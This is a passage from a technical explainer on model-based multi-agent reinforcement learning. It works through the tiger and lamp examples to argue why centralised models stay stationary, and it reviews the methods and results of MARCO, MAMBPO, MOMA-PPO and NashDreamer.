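The factors 0.5, r and q cancel, which leaves a probability of 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.97 for the left. This holds whether agent 2 usually listens or usually opens a door. With agent 1's record alone, the probability was 0.815 for one partner and 0.535 for the other.

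The general result is older than multi-agent reinforcement learning. Mahajan's notes prove it for a single decision-maker and cite Hans Witsenhausen's 1975 paper on the policy independence of conditional expectations for the general discussion. Sinha and colleagues cite the same paper to explain why their summaries, which discard part of the history, depend on the policy.

Planning research on Dec-POMDPs relies on the result routinely. Oliehoek and colleagues write the probability of a state given the joint history without any policy in it. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (2019) updates this probability one step at a time. If b is the current distribution over states, then after joint action a and joint observation o' the new one is

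b'(s') = O(o'|s',a) × Σ P(s'|s,a) × b(s) / C,

where the sum runs over s and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution, the joint belief, can replace the history without any loss. The history grows at every step, while the belief always has one number per state.

A learner can't calculate the belief, because the formula requires P and O, which the model is supposed to learn. It has to work from the raw history or from a learned summary, such as the memory of a recurrent network. If the summary, or a window of recent steps, omits relevant information, the policy-dependent weights reappear. For the delayed lamp, the current and previous steps are enough. In the tiger problem, while the agents keep listening, every past sound adds some evidence, so no fixed window is exactly sufficient.

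The proof also applies to stale data in a replay buffer, because the cancellation holds even if the policy changes at every step. Old and new transitions are therefore evidence about the same probabilities, and a joint-history model can learn from all of them. However, the buffer may contain too few examples of the histories that the agents reach now.

### What the proof assumes

The environment's rules must stay fixed, including the probabilities of the starting states. If these rules change, no choice of inputs from the current episode can make data collected before the change match the new environment.

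The policies must also depend only on what the record contains. Agents may randomise their actions, since the randomness carries no information about the hidden state, but they must not act on the hidden state or on private messages about it that are missing from the record.

Suppose both agents in the tiger problem listen once, and one hears the tiger on the left while the other hears it on the right. The two sounds cancel, so the correct probability is 0.5 for each side. Now suppose that agent 2 could secretly see the tiger, and listened 90% of the time when it was on the left but only 10% of the time when it was on the right. Agent 2's choice to listen is then also evidence, and the probability of "left" becomes 0.9 because the policy factors differ between the two hidden states and no longer cancel.

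Zhang and colleagues collect their training data with exploration policies that take the central state as an input. A joint-history model trained on the same data without the state could learn predictions that are correct only for those exploration policies. Their own model avoids this problem because its inputs include the state.

The record must also include everything the agents know. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011), in *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, study controllers that learn one another's observations and actions only after a delay. The probability of a state given only the shared data generally depends on the rules the controllers use to choose their actions, but given all the data it does not. They show that beliefs can be defined so that a controller's choice of rule affects them for only a limited number of steps, which depends on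 the delay.

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) addresses the same difficulty in games where players share only some of their information. It explicitly assumes "Strategy Independence of Beliefs", which would follow from the proof given the full joint history.

These requirements apply only to the model's training data. During execution, each agent still acts on its own history.

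### Separate networks can be stationary too

A centralised model is defined by its inputs and can contain any number of networks. For example, a separate network for each agent j could predict that agent's observation from the central state and the joint action. The correct prediction, Oʲ(oʲ|s',a), is the sum of the joint observation function O(o|s',a) over everything the other agents might observe. This sum does not depend on any agent's policy, so each network has a stationary target.

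A network shared by all the agents is still a per-agent model if it takes only one agent's observation and action at a time, because sharing parameters does not add the other agents' observations and actions to its input.

Separate networks can also give the wrong joint distribution when a rollout draws each agent's observation independently. The rollout gives the joint observation the probability O¹(o¹|s',a) × … × Oⁿ(oⁿ|s',a), which is correct only if the agents' observation errors are independent given the state s' and joint action a. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) explicitly makes a similar assumption. Independence holds in the standard tiger problem, where two listening agents both hear the correct side with probability 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

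Now change the tiger problem so that an echo in the hallway misleads both agents or neither. Each agent still hears the correct side 85% of the time, so the separate networks learn exactly the same predictions as before. Their product is now wrong:

| What the agents hear | True probability | Product of separate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Both hear the correct side | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Both hear the wrong side | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
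| They hear different sides | 0 | 0.255 |

This could teach the agents to avoid a plan that works. Suppose each agent opens the door opposite the sound it has just heard. The team earns 20 if both open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door and loses 100 if they open different doors. In the real environment, the plan's average reward is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. In imagined rollouts, it is about −12, because the agents open different doors about a quarter of the time.

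The error doesn't depend on the policies, so retraining on fresher data won't remove it. A model can avoid it by predicting the observations in sequence, with agent 1's sampled observation as an extra input to agent 2's prediction. It can also include the source of the error the observations share, here the echo, in the state. The observations are then independent given the state, so separate predictions are enough.

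### Leaving one learning agent out

The joint action has to include the action of every agent whose policy is changing. If a model leaves one out, it averages over what that agent might do, as in the marginalisation formula from the last section. The correct prediction then changes as that agent learns, even if the model conditions on the central state.

The lamp with ten switchers flips if at least one of them presses. Suppose the model's inputs include the actions of nine of them. When any of the nine presses, the lamp flips regardless of what the tenth does. When none of them presses, the probability of a flip is the probability that the tenth presses. If that probability rises from 0 to 0.05 during training, so does the correct prediction. With none of the switchers' actions among the inputs, similar changes in all ten moved the correct prediction from 0 to 0.40. Including most of the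 agents therefore made the drift much smaller in this case, but did not eliminate it. The drift would be larger if the missing agent had more influence.

The missing agent can also be outside the team. An opponent that adapts, or a person who gradually gets used to the robots, changes the correct predictions in the same way.

A model can safely leave out the actions of an agent whose fixed policy depends only on the current state. In one task from Willemsen and colleagues' experiments, three learning predators chase a prey that always follows the same rule, moving away from predators when they are close. The model can treat this rule as part of the environment's dynamics.

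If the prey's policy is fixed but uses memory, the model's state must include that memory. For example, if the prey also avoided places where it had met a predator earlier, its next move would depend on where the predators had been. Without the prey's memory in the state, the model's correct predictions would change as the predators learned to hunt in different places, even though the prey's policy had stayed the same.

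The table gives the general result for each set of inputs, assuming the environment's rules stay fixed. Here, a model is "Markov" if the rest of the joint history would not improve its prediction.

| Inputs | Markov? | Stationary? | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central state and joint action | Yes | Yes | None |
| Full joint history and joint action | Yes | Yes | Policies must use only what the history records |
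| Recent joint observations and joint actions | Not in general | Not in general | Both hold if the window contains everything relevant, as with 10 past steps in the countdown example |
| Current joint observation and joint action | Not in general | Not in general | Both hold if the joint observation identifies the state |
| One agent's full history and its own action | Not in general | Not in general | Stationary if the other agents' policies are fixed |
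| One agent's current observation and action | Not in general | Not in general | Both hold if the observation identifies the state and the other agents do not affect the target |
| Central state and the actions of all agents but one learner | Only if the missing agent's choice depends on the current state alone | No | Both hold if the missing agent's action does not affect the target |

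## How does a centralised observation model work, and what has it achieved?

Zhang and colleagues introduced the argument that centralised observation models avoid the drift of per-agent ones in a paper posted online in 2021, which also presented MARCO (Multi-Agent RL with Centralized Models and Exploration). MARCO learns a full model of a Dec-POMDP and trains the agents inside it. On three small cooperative tasks, it needed 12 to 20 times fewer real samples than model-free methods. The experiments include no per-agent model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that reduction comes from the model being stationary.

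### What MARCO learns

One of the test tasks is the switch riddle. At each time step, one of three agents, picked at random, enters an interrogation room with a light switch. Every agent observes whether it is in the room, but only the agent inside sees whether the light is on. That agent can turn the light on or off, do nothing, or choose "Tell", which ends the episode. "Tell" earns the team 1 if all three agents have visited the room and −1 if not. If nobody chooses it within six steps, the team gets 0. The light is the agents' only means of communication, so they have to develop a convention for using it.

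A per-agent model would go out of date as the agents formed a convention for using the switch. Early in training, when they flip it at random, a lit bulb carries little information about who has visited. Later it may be strong evidence that "Tell" is safe. A model that takes the central state as input avoids this problem. The state has to record who has visited, since the reward depends on it, and "Tell" earns 1 whenever that record is complete, whatever the convention.

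MARCO has four main models, each a separate neural network. Here s and a are the current state and joint action, and a prime marks the next time step:

| Model | Predicts | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Next state s' | s and a |
| Observation | Joint observation o' | s' and a |
| Reward | Team reward r | s, a and s' |
| Termination | Whether the episode ends | s and a |

In an imagined step, each agent picks an action based on its own history. The dynamics model then generates the next state, the observation model converts that state into each agent's observation, and the other two models predict the reward and whether the episode ends. The agents' policies never receive the central state.

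For the two tasks based on the riddle, Zhang and colleagues added a fifth model that predicts which actions are available in each state. The model-free methods got the true list of available actions, which, if anything, put MARCO at a slight disadvantage.

All the models learn by maximum likelihood. If the dynamics model gives probability 0.8 to the state that came next, its loss for that transition is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, whereas a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. In the switch tasks, the dynamics model generates the next state piece by piece with a recurrent network, so later pieces can depend on earlier ones. This avoids the kind of error that independent predictions caused in the echo example.

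MARCO also trains several copies of some models, known as an ensemble. The copies tend to agree where data are plentiful and to make different mistakes where data are scarce. Each rollout uses randomly chosen copies, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the mistakes of any one of them. In the switch tasks, MARCO uses five dynamics models and a single copy of every other model. In the third task, it uses three dynamics models and three reward models.

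### How the agents learn inside the model

MARCO's training loop extends Dyna with a separate policy for collecting data:

1. Collect an initial dataset in the real environment with random actions.
2. Fit the models to all the data so far.
3. Train the agents' policies on imagined rollouts.
4. Train an exploration policy on imagined rollouts too, with a bonus for reaching situations where the ensemble disagrees.
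5. Run the exploration policy in the real environment and add the results to the dataset.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget of real samples runs out.

Step 3 can use any model-free method. Zhang and colleagues used three, all of which give each agent a recurrent network that estimates the value of its actions from its own history. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns these values separately and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Value decomposition networks (VDN) train the agents together so that the sum of their values matches the team's return. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that may also use the central state. This function never decreases when one agent's value rises, so the agents can each pick their own best action and still arrive at the joint action with the highest learned value, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent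 Reinforcement Learning* explains.

Learning inside a stationary model can still be non-stationary. With IQL in MARCO's model, each agent faces teammates whose policies keep changing, as it would in the real environment. But the model can simulate the current teammates correctly at every stage, without new real data each time their policies change.

### Results on three tasks

The second task adds a bridge to the switch riddle. All three agents start on the left and must take three steps to the right before the riddle begins. While crossing, an agent can move left, move right or end the episode with a reward of 0. An episode lasts at most nine steps.

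The third task, the simple reference game, has two agents and three coloured landmarks. Each agent should move close to its assigned landmark, but only its partner can see which one that is. At every step, each agent moves and sends one of ten messages. The agents therefore have to work out what the messages mean while learning where to go.

Zhang and colleagues chose communication tasks deliberately, because one agent's beliefs then depend directly on the others' policies. For each task they picked the most sample-efficient of the three model-free methods as the baseline and used the same method inside MARCO's model. These are the approximate numbers of real samples each approach needed to learn the optimal policy, over 8 runs:

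| Task | Method | Without a model | With MARCO | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch riddle | IQL | 200,000 | 10,000 | 20-fold |
| Simple reference game | QMIX | 1 million | 50,000 | 20-fold |
| Switch riddle with bridge | VDN | 600,000 | 50,000 | 12-fold |

The paper's main text attributes the numbers in the table's first row to the bridge task. The table follows the figure caption instead, because it fits the rest of the paper better: MARCO stopped collecting data at 10,000 samples in the plain riddle and at 50,000 in the other two tasks.

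When performance is measured against the number of policy training steps, MARCO only matches the model-free methods. Its agents needed about as much training as model-free agents, but most of that training used experience generated by the learned model.

The comparison is fairly careful by the standards of the field, because it uses the best baseline for each task and repeats every experiment eight times. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cites a meta-analysis of 75 papers on cooperative learning, which found that most used a single environment and a third reported no measure of uncertainty. However, the tasks in this comparison are small, with at most three agents, and two of them are versions of the same riddle.

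The bigger limitation is that every baseline was model-free. MARCO differs from these baselines in several ways. It has a model, the model is centralised, a special exploration policy collects the data, and the agents' policies are updated many more times per real sample. The extra updates alone can speed up learning slightly, as in the experiments by Janner and colleagues. A per-agent model might also have saved many samples, even if it drifted. Measuring the benefit of stationarity would require changing only the model's inputs while keeping the learning method, exploration policy and data budget the same. The experiments do not include that test or a comparison with the joint-observation model that Zhang and colleagues criticise.

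### Why a stationary model can still be wrong

Zhang and colleagues say their model can be accurate for all the policies the agents try. A stationary target makes this possible but does not guarantee it, because the data may not cover the situations that new policies reach.

Suppose two agents each have a switch for the same lamp. Pressing either switch flips the lamp, but pressing both at once blows a fuse. Early in training, each agent presses on 1% of steps, independently of the other, so a centralised model trained on 10,000 transitions has only about one example of a blown fuse. If each agent then learns to press half the time, still independently, both press together on a quarter of steps, and the model may be badly wrong on all of those steps.

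Fixing this model requires only more examples of double presses. It can keep all its existing data, whereas a drifting per-agent model has to unlearn its old data.

Janner and colleagues derive a bound for the single-agent case that separates two sources of error. Let ε_m be the model's average error on data from the old policy, and let ε_π be the largest difference between the old and new policies in any state. Both are measured in total variation distance, the largest amount by which two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event. If rewards are at most r_max in size, the new policy's real return falls short of its imagined return by at most

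2γ r_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and ε_m = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 1.8 if the policy hasn't changed. If the policy has also shifted by 0.01, the limit rises to 5.8. The bound is pessimistic because it is based on worst-case generalisation. In experiments, models generalised well enough to make short rollouts worthwhile.

More training on old data doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate for the current policy. In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2022) trained models on four simulated robot tasks with a single agent and fixed physics. The models' average error over data from all past policies was low, but their error on data from the current policy could be much higher. Training them to convergence on the stored data did not noticeably reduce the error on new data. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to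 the networks' limited capacity, some of which goes into fitting situations that the current policy no longer visits. They therefore drew more of the training data from past policies that resemble the current one, which made learning faster and improved the final policies.

An experiment by Smith and Wellman (2024), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, shows how much the variety of training data can matter. They trained seven models of a two-player apple-picking game. Each model received both players' observations and actions and learned from a million transitions. The datasets differed only in which policies played: a random policy, two trained policies (called A and B here), or some mixture. They tested each model on 16 pairings of policies, including some with a trained policy absent from all the training data.

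| Trained policies in the data | Observation loss without random play | Observation loss with random play |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.63 |
| A | 5.33 | 1.99 |
| B | 4.25 | 1.83 |
| A and B | 3.76 | 1.45 |

Adding random play cut the loss by about half or more with the same amount of data. It made no measurable difference to the reward loss, and it sometimes lowered accuracy, which is how often the model's top prediction was right. The highest accuracy for observations was 0.83, from a model trained only on play by the trained policies, compared with 0.68 for the model trained on all three. So broad data reduced the worst errors but could also make the model somewhat less accurate on typical play. The players in this game are self-interested, unlike those in a Dec-POMDP team, but the problem of coverage is the same.

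### Collecting data where the model is uncertain

In most Dyna-style methods, the agents collect real data using their current policies. Zhang and colleagues argue that this wastes samples, because the agents keep revisiting situations the model already predicts well. MARCO instead uses an exploration policy that targets situations where the ensemble's predictions disagree.

To measure disagreement, MARCO takes each number that the models output, computes its variance across the copies and adds up the variances. The total, r̃, becomes a bonus:

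exploration reward = R̂ + λ r̃,

where R̂ is the predicted task reward and λ controls the size of the bonus. The experiments used λ = 2.

For example, suppose five models predict the probability that a light will come on. If they all predict 0.5, the variance is 0 and there is no bonus. If they predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the variance is 0.08 and the bonus is 0.16. The average prediction is the same, but in the second case more data would help, so disagreement is a better guide than unpredictability to where data is needed. A fair coin always remains unpredictable, but once the models have been trained on enough tosses, they all predict 0.5 and the bonus disappears.

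The formula includes the task reward so that exploration stays relevant to the task. A cooperative task often has many optimal joint policies, each using only a small part of the possible states and actions. The agents need to learn only one of these policies, so the model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere.

The exploration policy also receives the central state, which helps it return quickly to the edge of what the model has learned. Each agent still picks only its own action, because a single policy that chose among all joint actions would have too many options. Like the agents' policies, the exploration policy trains entirely inside the model and uses no real samples.

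The bridge task shows why this matters. Under random play, each of the three agents avoids "End episode" with probability 2/3 at each step, so the chance that at least one of them ends the episode is 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70. The paper prints this as 0.3, which is the chance that the episode continues. The correct figure strengthens the paper's point, because only about 2.6% of random episodes get through three steps without an agent ending them. The fastest crossing, in which every agent moves right three times in a row, has a probability of (1/3)⁹, or about 1 in 20,000. Random episodes last about 1.4 steps on average, so 10,000 random steps contain about 7,000 episodes and may well include no crossing.

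If the data contains no bridge crossing, every reward in it is 0, whether the agents walk or end the episode. Training on those rewards alone therefore doesn't teach the agents to move right. The exploration bonus encourages them to do so, because ending the episode means missing all later bonuses and the unexplored situations are further along the bridge.

Zhang and colleagues tested the exploration policy by changing it in two ways, both on the bridge task and over 8 runs:

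- They removed it and let the agents' current policies collect the data, with a random action 10% of the time. MARCO then failed to solve the task.
- They kept it but set λ to 0, so that it pursued only the predicted task reward. The agents ended up with a suboptimal policy, even though the exploration policy still received the central state.

Plotting 5,000 state-action pairs that the agents visited at four points in training showed that, from 100,000 training steps onwards, the agents visited a much wider range of them with the exploration policy than without it.

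These tests show that a centralised model can fail when its data are poor. But "End episode" makes the bridge task unusually hard to explore, and the paper reports no similar tests on the other two tasks. Both versions also kept the centralised model, so the tests do not measure the effect of its inputs.

Another limitation is that uncertainty about the observations did not guide exploration in any of the three tasks. In the switch tasks, only the dynamics model has several copies, so only disagreement about the next state can create an exploration bonus. In the reference game, disagreement about the reward counts as well. Leaving out observation uncertainty probably did little harm in the switch tasks, where the observations follow directly from the state, but it could matter in a task with noisy or complicated observations.

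### How many samples a centralised model needs in theory

Zhang and colleagues motivate their approach by comparing the number of joint policies with the size of a centralised model. If each of n agents has |A| actions, |O| observations and H time steps, the number of deterministic joint policies is

(|A|^((|O|^H − 1)/(|O| − 1)))ⁿ.

If two agents each have two actions and two observations and act for three steps, each agent can have 1 history at the first decision, 2 at the second and 4 at the third. Its policy therefore specifies 7 actions, which makes 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 128² = 16,384 joint policies. There are about a billion joint policies with four steps and more than 10¹⁸ with five.

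The model is far smaller. If the same problem has four states, the model covers 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of state and joint action, however long the episode lasts. A learner can estimate the transition probabilities and rewards for these combinations once and then use the estimates to evaluate any policy.

To turn this into a guarantee, Zhang and colleagues adapted R-MAX, an older method for learning with a table of counts. They describe it as an algorithm for MDPs, although Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that it was among the earliest model-based methods for several agents and could solve zero-sum games. The adapted version works as follows:

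1. Count how often each combination of state and joint action has occurred. After m visits, the combination is "known".
2. For known combinations, use the observed transition frequencies and average rewards.
3. For unknown ones, pretend that the state stays the same and the team earns the maximum reward at every step.
4. Estimate the value of every possible joint policy inside this model and follow the best one.
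5. Repeat the evaluation whenever another combination becomes known.

The optimism in step 3 drives exploration. If the best policy in the model stays mostly among known combinations, its estimated value is reliable and the policy is close to optimal in the real environment. Otherwise, following the policy leads to unknown combinations and produces useful data. Each combination needs only m visits, so this exploration eventually ends.

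The proof makes four assumptions: the sets of states, actions and observations are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes have a fixed maximum length, and observations are a deterministic function of the state. The algorithm must also see the central state during training. Write |**A**| for the number of joint actions and V_max for the largest possible return. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy is within 2ε of the best one in all but

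O( |S||**A**| × (|S| + ln(|S||**A**|/δ)) × V_max³ × ln(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε³) )

episodes. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Halving ε multiplies the bound by eight, and doubling the number of states roughly quadruples it.

The number of episodes is therefore polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have nearly 10 million. The guarantee is therefore much less useful for large teams than for small ones.

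The Dec-POMDP also remains hard to solve, because step 4 evaluates every joint policy, which is already infeasible with five time steps in the small example above. The model reduces the number of real episodes, but a computer still has to search through the policies. MARCO replaces that exhaustive search with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can handle larger problems, but the algorithm's guarantee does not apply to it.

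### From model error to policy error

The R-MAX proof relies on a result known as the simulation lemma, which limits how much an inaccurate model can distort the value of a policy. Let ε_R be the model's largest reward error over all states and joint actions. For transitions, add up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every next state, and let ε_P be the largest such total. The lemma then says that for any joint policy, the real and imagined values differ by at most

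ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P V_max/(2(1 − γ)).

The proof looks at one step at a time. Call the largest difference in value Δ. At each step, the model can get the reward wrong by ε_R. It can also put probability on the wrong next states. Since values range from 0 to V_max, this changes the expected future value by at most ε_P V_max/2. Finally, the values of the next states may themselves be wrong by up to Δ. Discounting the two future terms gives

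Δ ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P V_max/2 + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

In the lamp example, if a press always flips the lamp but the model gives a flip a probability of 0.99, the probabilities of flipping and not flipping are each off by 0.01, so ε_P = 0.02. If the model predicts rewards perfectly, γ = 0.9 and V_max = 10, its value for any policy is off by at most 0.9 × 0.02 × 10/(2 × 0.1) = 0.9. Agents that pick the policy with the highest value in the model lose at most 1.8 compared with the truly best policy, because the model's value may be 0.9 too high for the policy they chose and 0.9 too low for the best one.

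The lemma quantifies the advantage of a centralised model, since one limit on the model's error covers every joint policy the agents might try. A per-agent model has no fixed correct probabilities to be measured against, so a small error now puts no limit on its error after the other agents have learned.

The lemma depends on the largest error anywhere, including in combinations the agents have never tried, which is why R-MAX has to treat unknown combinations separately. The limit also becomes loose over long horizons. With γ = 0.99, the value used in MARCO's experiments, and V_max = 100, the same transition error of 0.02 allows a value error of 99 out of a possible 100. Actual errors in episodes of six or nine steps would be much smaller, but the lemma offers little practical assurance at that setting.

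The lemma also assumes that the model's observations are exact. This is reasonable in the adapted R-MAX, because observations are deterministic and a single visit reveals them. MARCO's observation model, however, is a neural network whose errors can lead an agent to choose a different action. The theory therefore supports learning the transitions and rewards centrally, but it doesn't cover errors in a learned observation model.

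### Limits and later work

One limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is that the exploration policy sees the central state, so it may collect data in places the agents could never reach with their own observations. In the switch riddle, for instance, it can choose "Tell" at the right moment without any convention for the light. Those samples are accurate, but they may not cover what happens while the agents are still working out a convention.

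The other limitation is computing time, since MARCO has to train models as well as policies. Each experiment took less than 12 hours on a single graphics processor, which is a short time if real samples are hard to collect. For tasks with a fast simulator, such as those in the paper, the extra computing time would not be worth the samples it saves. Zhang and colleagues also left tasks with image observations to future work.

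No published test appears to compare MARCO directly with a per-agent or joint-observation model. Reviews of the field have tended to omit MARCO. The 2022 survey by Wang, Zhang and Zhang lists 13 model-based methods, but not MARCO. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls a model of a Dec-POMDP "naturally centralized" but discusses four other systems instead of MARCO.

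*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (Barde, Foerster and colleagues, 2023) is the closest follow-up to MARCO and shares an author with it. It studies teams that must learn from a fixed dataset, which makes coordination difficult. If the data contain two good strategies, such as everyone passing on the left or everyone passing on the right, each agent may learn a different one, and the agents never get to try out the combination. Its method, MOMA-PPO, trains an ensemble of centralised models on the data and lets the agents practise together inside it. Because these models take the central state and the joint action as inputs, they can simulate combinations of policies that never played together in the data, as long as the data cover the situations that result.

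MOMA-PPO uses the ensemble's disagreement in the opposite way to MARCO. It subtracts a penalty from the reward where the models disagree, and cuts a rollout short when they disagree too much. MARCO can send agents into uncertain areas to collect the missing data, but MOMA-PPO learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more, so the safest course is to avoid those areas. As a result, the agents may miss good strategies that lie far from the data.

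Barde and colleagues report that MOMA-PPO clearly outperformed model-free methods on tasks that required close coordination, including simulated robots in which each agent saw only part of the robot's state. This supports the use of centralised models beyond MARCO's three tasks. However, they did not test a learned observation model, because they assume that the functions that turn states into observations are known. They also compare their method only with model-free ones, so their results do not isolate the benefit of stationarity.

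## Can joint observations replace the true state?

MARCO and MOMA-PPO give their models the central state, which a simulator can supply. Outside a simulator, the only available data may be a log of what every agent observed and did. The latest joint observation can replace the state if it contains all the relevant information. If it doesn't, the model has to build a substitute from the joint history, and training can produce a bad substitute even when the history contains enough information for a good one.

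### Predicting from the latest joint observation

MAMBPO, short for Multi-Agent Model-Based Policy Optimization, takes the simpler route. Willemsen and colleagues designed it for groups of robots that pool their records during training and act separately afterwards. Its model predicts the next joint observation and the team's reward from the current joint observation and joint action:

(o', r) ~ P̂(o', r|o, a).

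The rest closely follows the single-agent method of Janner and colleagues. An ensemble of ten networks learns by maximum likelihood from stored transitions. Each imagined rollout starts from a stored joint observation and lasts one step. The agents then train on these imagined steps, with about 10% real data mixed in.

The baseline, MASAC (Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic), trains the same kind of policies and critics without a model. In cooperative navigation, the agents must cover three targets without colliding. In predator-prey, three agents chase a prey that follows a fixed rule. The results are averages over five runs:

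| Task | Episodes MAMBPO needed to match MASAC's score after 5,000 | Saving | Success rate after 5,000 episodes, MASAC | Success rate after 5,000 episodes, MAMBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 2,980 | 1.7 times | 25.9% | 37.1% |
| Predator-prey | 1,340 | 3.7 times | 76.3% | 98.8% |

MAMBPO also makes ten policy updates per real step, while standard MASAC makes one. When Willemsen and colleagues gave MASAC ten updates, it did no better in navigation and failed to learn in predator-prey. The gains therefore depend on the imagined data. As with MARCO, the comparison doesn't include a per-agent model, so the experiments don't measure what the joint inputs contribute.

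### Why these tasks hide the weakness

Willemsen and colleagues require that the joint observation given to MAMBPO's critic be about as informative as the full state. MAMBPO's model has the same inputs as the critic, so the requirement applies to it too.

Both tasks nearly meet this condition. In navigation, every agent observes the relative positions of all the other agents and targets. In predator-prey, the agents also observe the prey's relative velocity. Positions and velocities largely determine how these simple simulated bodies move next, so there is little hidden information for the model to average over.

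Two design choices in MAMBPO make the tasks easier still. Its policies react only to the current observation, so rollouts don't have to produce a believable history. Its rollouts also last only one step, so errors from missing information can't build up.

A task with real hidden state, such as the lamp that flashes two steps after a press, would be harder because even a one-step prediction depends on how often the switcher used to press. Neither of MAMBPO's tasks tests this.

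The model did have trouble predicting the prey's velocity, for which its R² (1 is perfect) levelled off at about 0.60. Willemsen and colleagues suspect that this is because the model doesn't receive the prey's actions as input. Policy drift is an unlikely cause, since the prey follows a fixed rule. In that task the agents stopped improving at about the same time as the model, so the model's errors may have limited the agents.

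Barde and colleagues write that the joint observation fully reveals the environment in "most problems", which they call Dec-MDPs. Garrido-Merchán's dictionary of reinforcement learning and game theory lists Dec-MDP as the reinforcement-learning name for what game theorists call joint observability. MOMA-PPO relies on this property because its model has no memory. Barde and colleagues don't support "most" with a count, and their claim probably fits simulated robots better than tasks with hidden cards, delayed effects or rooms that no agent is watching.

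### Building a state from the joint history

NashDreamer, which Holeček and Lisý tested on rock-paper-scissors, gives its model a memory. It is a method for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, not for Dec-POMDP teams. But the way it builds a state doesn't depend on how the players share rewards.

It extends DreamerV3, a single-agent system, and has five main parts:

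- The recurrent state is a memory that the model updates at each step from its previous state and both players' actions.
- The encoder takes the recurrent state and both players' new observations, and outputs a short code for whatever the recurrent state could not have predicted, such as which card the dealer turned over.
- The dynamics predictor estimates the probability of each code from the recurrent state alone.
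- The decoders turn the recurrent state and the code into a reward, an end-of-game signal, and each player's legal actions and observation.
- Each player has a private memory, built only from that player's own actions and observations. The player's policy receives this memory and the list of legal actions.

During training on real games, the encoder supplies the codes. An imagined game has no real observations to encode, so the model samples a code from the dynamics predictor instead. The decoders then generate each player's observations, which become the inputs to the private memories.

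In the delayed-lamp example, this design can retain the switcher's press until the lamp flashes, which MAMBPO cannot do. The press enters the recurrent state as part of the joint action.

DreamerV3 needs its observation decoder only as a training signal, because its policy works directly from the model's internal state. In NashDreamer, a policy that did this would leak one player's cards to the other, so NashDreamer needs its decoder during imagined games. If the decoder generates the wrong card, the player's private memory records the wrong card.

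The private memories are trained on two further targets. The first is to reconstruct the model's central state from both memories together, and the second is to reconstruct each player's latest observation and action from that player's memory alone. Holeček and Lisý explain that the first target isn't sufficient because, in a game where one player sees everything, that player's memory could satisfy it alone, and the other player's memory could contain anything.

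### What the players must know between them

The central state can be reconstructed from the two memories only if the players' combined knowledge determines it. Holeček and Lisý assume that the two players' action-observation histories together identify everything that has happened in the game, and they call this collective observability.

Collective observability is weaker than joint observability, which requires the *current* observations to identify the state. The delayed lamp is collectively observable because the switcher's history includes every press, but it is not jointly observable.

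The tiger problem seems to violate even the weaker condition, since no number of noisy sounds reveals the tiger's position for certain. Holeček and Lisý argue that the assumption is not very restrictive, because one can postpone a chance event until a player first observes its outcome. In the tiger problem, the rewritten environment would first draw the sounds, with the same overall probabilities as in the original. It would draw the tiger's position only when somebody opens a door, using the probabilities that the earlier sounds imply, so the agents couldn't tell the two environments apart.

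The rewritten problem is harder to model, though. In the original, one fact (left or right) determines the chances of every sound. In the rewritten problem, those chances depend on the whole record of sounds so far, which the recurrent state has to summarise correctly.

### Results in five games

Holeček and Lisý ran two policy-learning methods, Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD) and Magnetic Mirror Descent (MMD), with and without the learned model, and compared the results at equal numbers of real games, using 10 random seeds. Their main measure is exploitability, the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to the best response to the other's strategy.

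Exploitability can be calculated exactly in the smaller games. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where neither player sees the other's marks, RNaD with the model needed about a quarter as many real interactions to reach plain RNaD's final exploitability. In Goofspiel, players secretly bid cards for prizes and learn only who won each round. With five cards, the model again saved many interactions, but replaying old games saved about as many. MMD gained little there because it had mostly converged before imagined training began.

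For the two larger games, Holeček and Lisý trained opponents to exploit the finished policies and took the best result as a lower bound on exploitability. The table shows the averages at the end of training:

| Game | Method | Exploitability without the model | Exploitability with the model | Win rate of the version with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | RNaD | 0.356 | 0.168 | 49.7% |
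| Goofspiel, 13 cards | MMD | 0.732 | 0.763 | 48.9% |
| Battleship, 5 × 5 | RNaD | 1.155 | 1.169 | 56.7% |
| Battleship, 5 × 5 | MMD | 1.022 | 0.817 | 56.5% |

The model roughly halved RNaD's exploitability in Goofspiel and reduced MMD's in Battleship. In the other two rows, it did not lower final exploitability. In Battleship, RNaD with the model was ahead after a third of the updates, at 1.199 against 1.416, but plain RNaD caught up. The win rates come from direct play between the versions with and without the model, and a player can be harder to exploit without winning more often against one particular opponent. In Goofspiel, the model made no difference to win rates, even for RNaD.

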